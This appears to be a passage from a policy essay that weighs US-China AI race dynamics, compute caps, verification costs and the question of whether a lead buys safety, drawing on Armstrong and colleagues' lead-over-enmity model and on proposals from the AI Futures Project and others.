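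According to the scenario, growth under such a ceiling could start another arms race. Astral Codex Ten gives an example in which the American economy grows by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%. If they start at the same size, the American economy is about nine times as large after ten years. In response, the plan would confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor. Monitoring would show China how fast it was falling behind, but the two governments would still have to agree on what to do about it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises the plan for describing at length how each side could destroy the other's compute while leaving out procedures for making decisions. The first serious dispute would probably be over how many chips each side may add.

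80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists research transparency among the plan's main principles. Data centres that train advanced systems would publish their methods, while those serving customers could stay private. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take greater risks when they know more about one another's capabilities. But the teams in that model can't make agreements, and two states that want a cap neither can secretly break need this information.

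The hardware for checking compliance looks affordable. Rodriguez and Cox report an initial cost of less than $10 billion, plus perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the price of each new data centre. Political agreement is the bigger obstacle, and the plan's authors give it or something similar only a 5% to 20% chance.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also proposes an agreement that relies on a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would restrict large training runs and dangerous research but let people keep using existing AI. This would help a follower by slowing a breakout at the research stage, but the leader could still run far more copies of any AI the agreement allowed.

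### Whether a lead buys safety

*Racing to the Precipice* argues that when capabilities are public, a larger lead lets the leader take more precautions. In its model, the leader's safety is Δ/*e*, where Δ is the size of the lead and *e* is the enmity between the teams. Anthropic similarly argues that if Chinese laboratories are close behind, American companies will feel pressure to release models sooner, and governments will hesitate to regulate them. It adds that talks with China about safety are most likely to succeed while the United States is well ahead.

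The leader can also use part of its compute lead for precautions. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety rules people actually propose would reduce America's tenfold compute advantage by perhaps 1% or 2%, and a 2% reduction would leave a lead of 9.8 to 1. Under a cap, the leader could give up far more. With 8 units of compute to the follower's 1, it could use half for safety research and still have four times the follower's total for everything else.

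But the leader has to choose to use its advantage this way, and trying to get ahead may change how others behave. Amodei admits that being the leading company "also accelerates the field". Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if America gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces American export controls partly to the belief that whoever reaches general AI first wins. If the controls lead Beijing to share that belief, it has more reason to race.

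Armstrong and colleagues' formula can also represent this objection. If the leader is 0.2 ahead and enmity is 0.4, its safety is 0.5. If it doubles its lead to 0.4 by methods that also double enmity to 0.8, its safety is still 0.5, and both sides have spent a great deal of money. Extending the lead increases safety only if it doesn't make rivals proportionately more hostile. Better engineering at home probably meets that condition more easily than cutting off a rival's chips, though chip controls widen the gap more.

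Supporters of a lead disagree with the AI Futures Project about when to offer a deal. Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, would wait until it was clear that the United States would win decisively. In his plan, China would then have to negotiate, and the United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs in exchange for limits on dangerous AI. But a rival that sees this moment coming has a strong reason to act before it arrives, and would have little reason to trust the promise afterwards.

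Lifland would start sooner, pausing American AI research to show China that the United States was serious and then trying very hard to negotiate. If that failed, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he now regrets writing a scenario in which so little happens inside the United States before the deal, because serious rules at home would make China more likely to agree. In an open race, such a gesture could shrink America's lead in model quality by several months. A leader whose advantage lies in the number of its AI workers would lose much less by pausing research, because it would still have eight times as many chips when the talks began.
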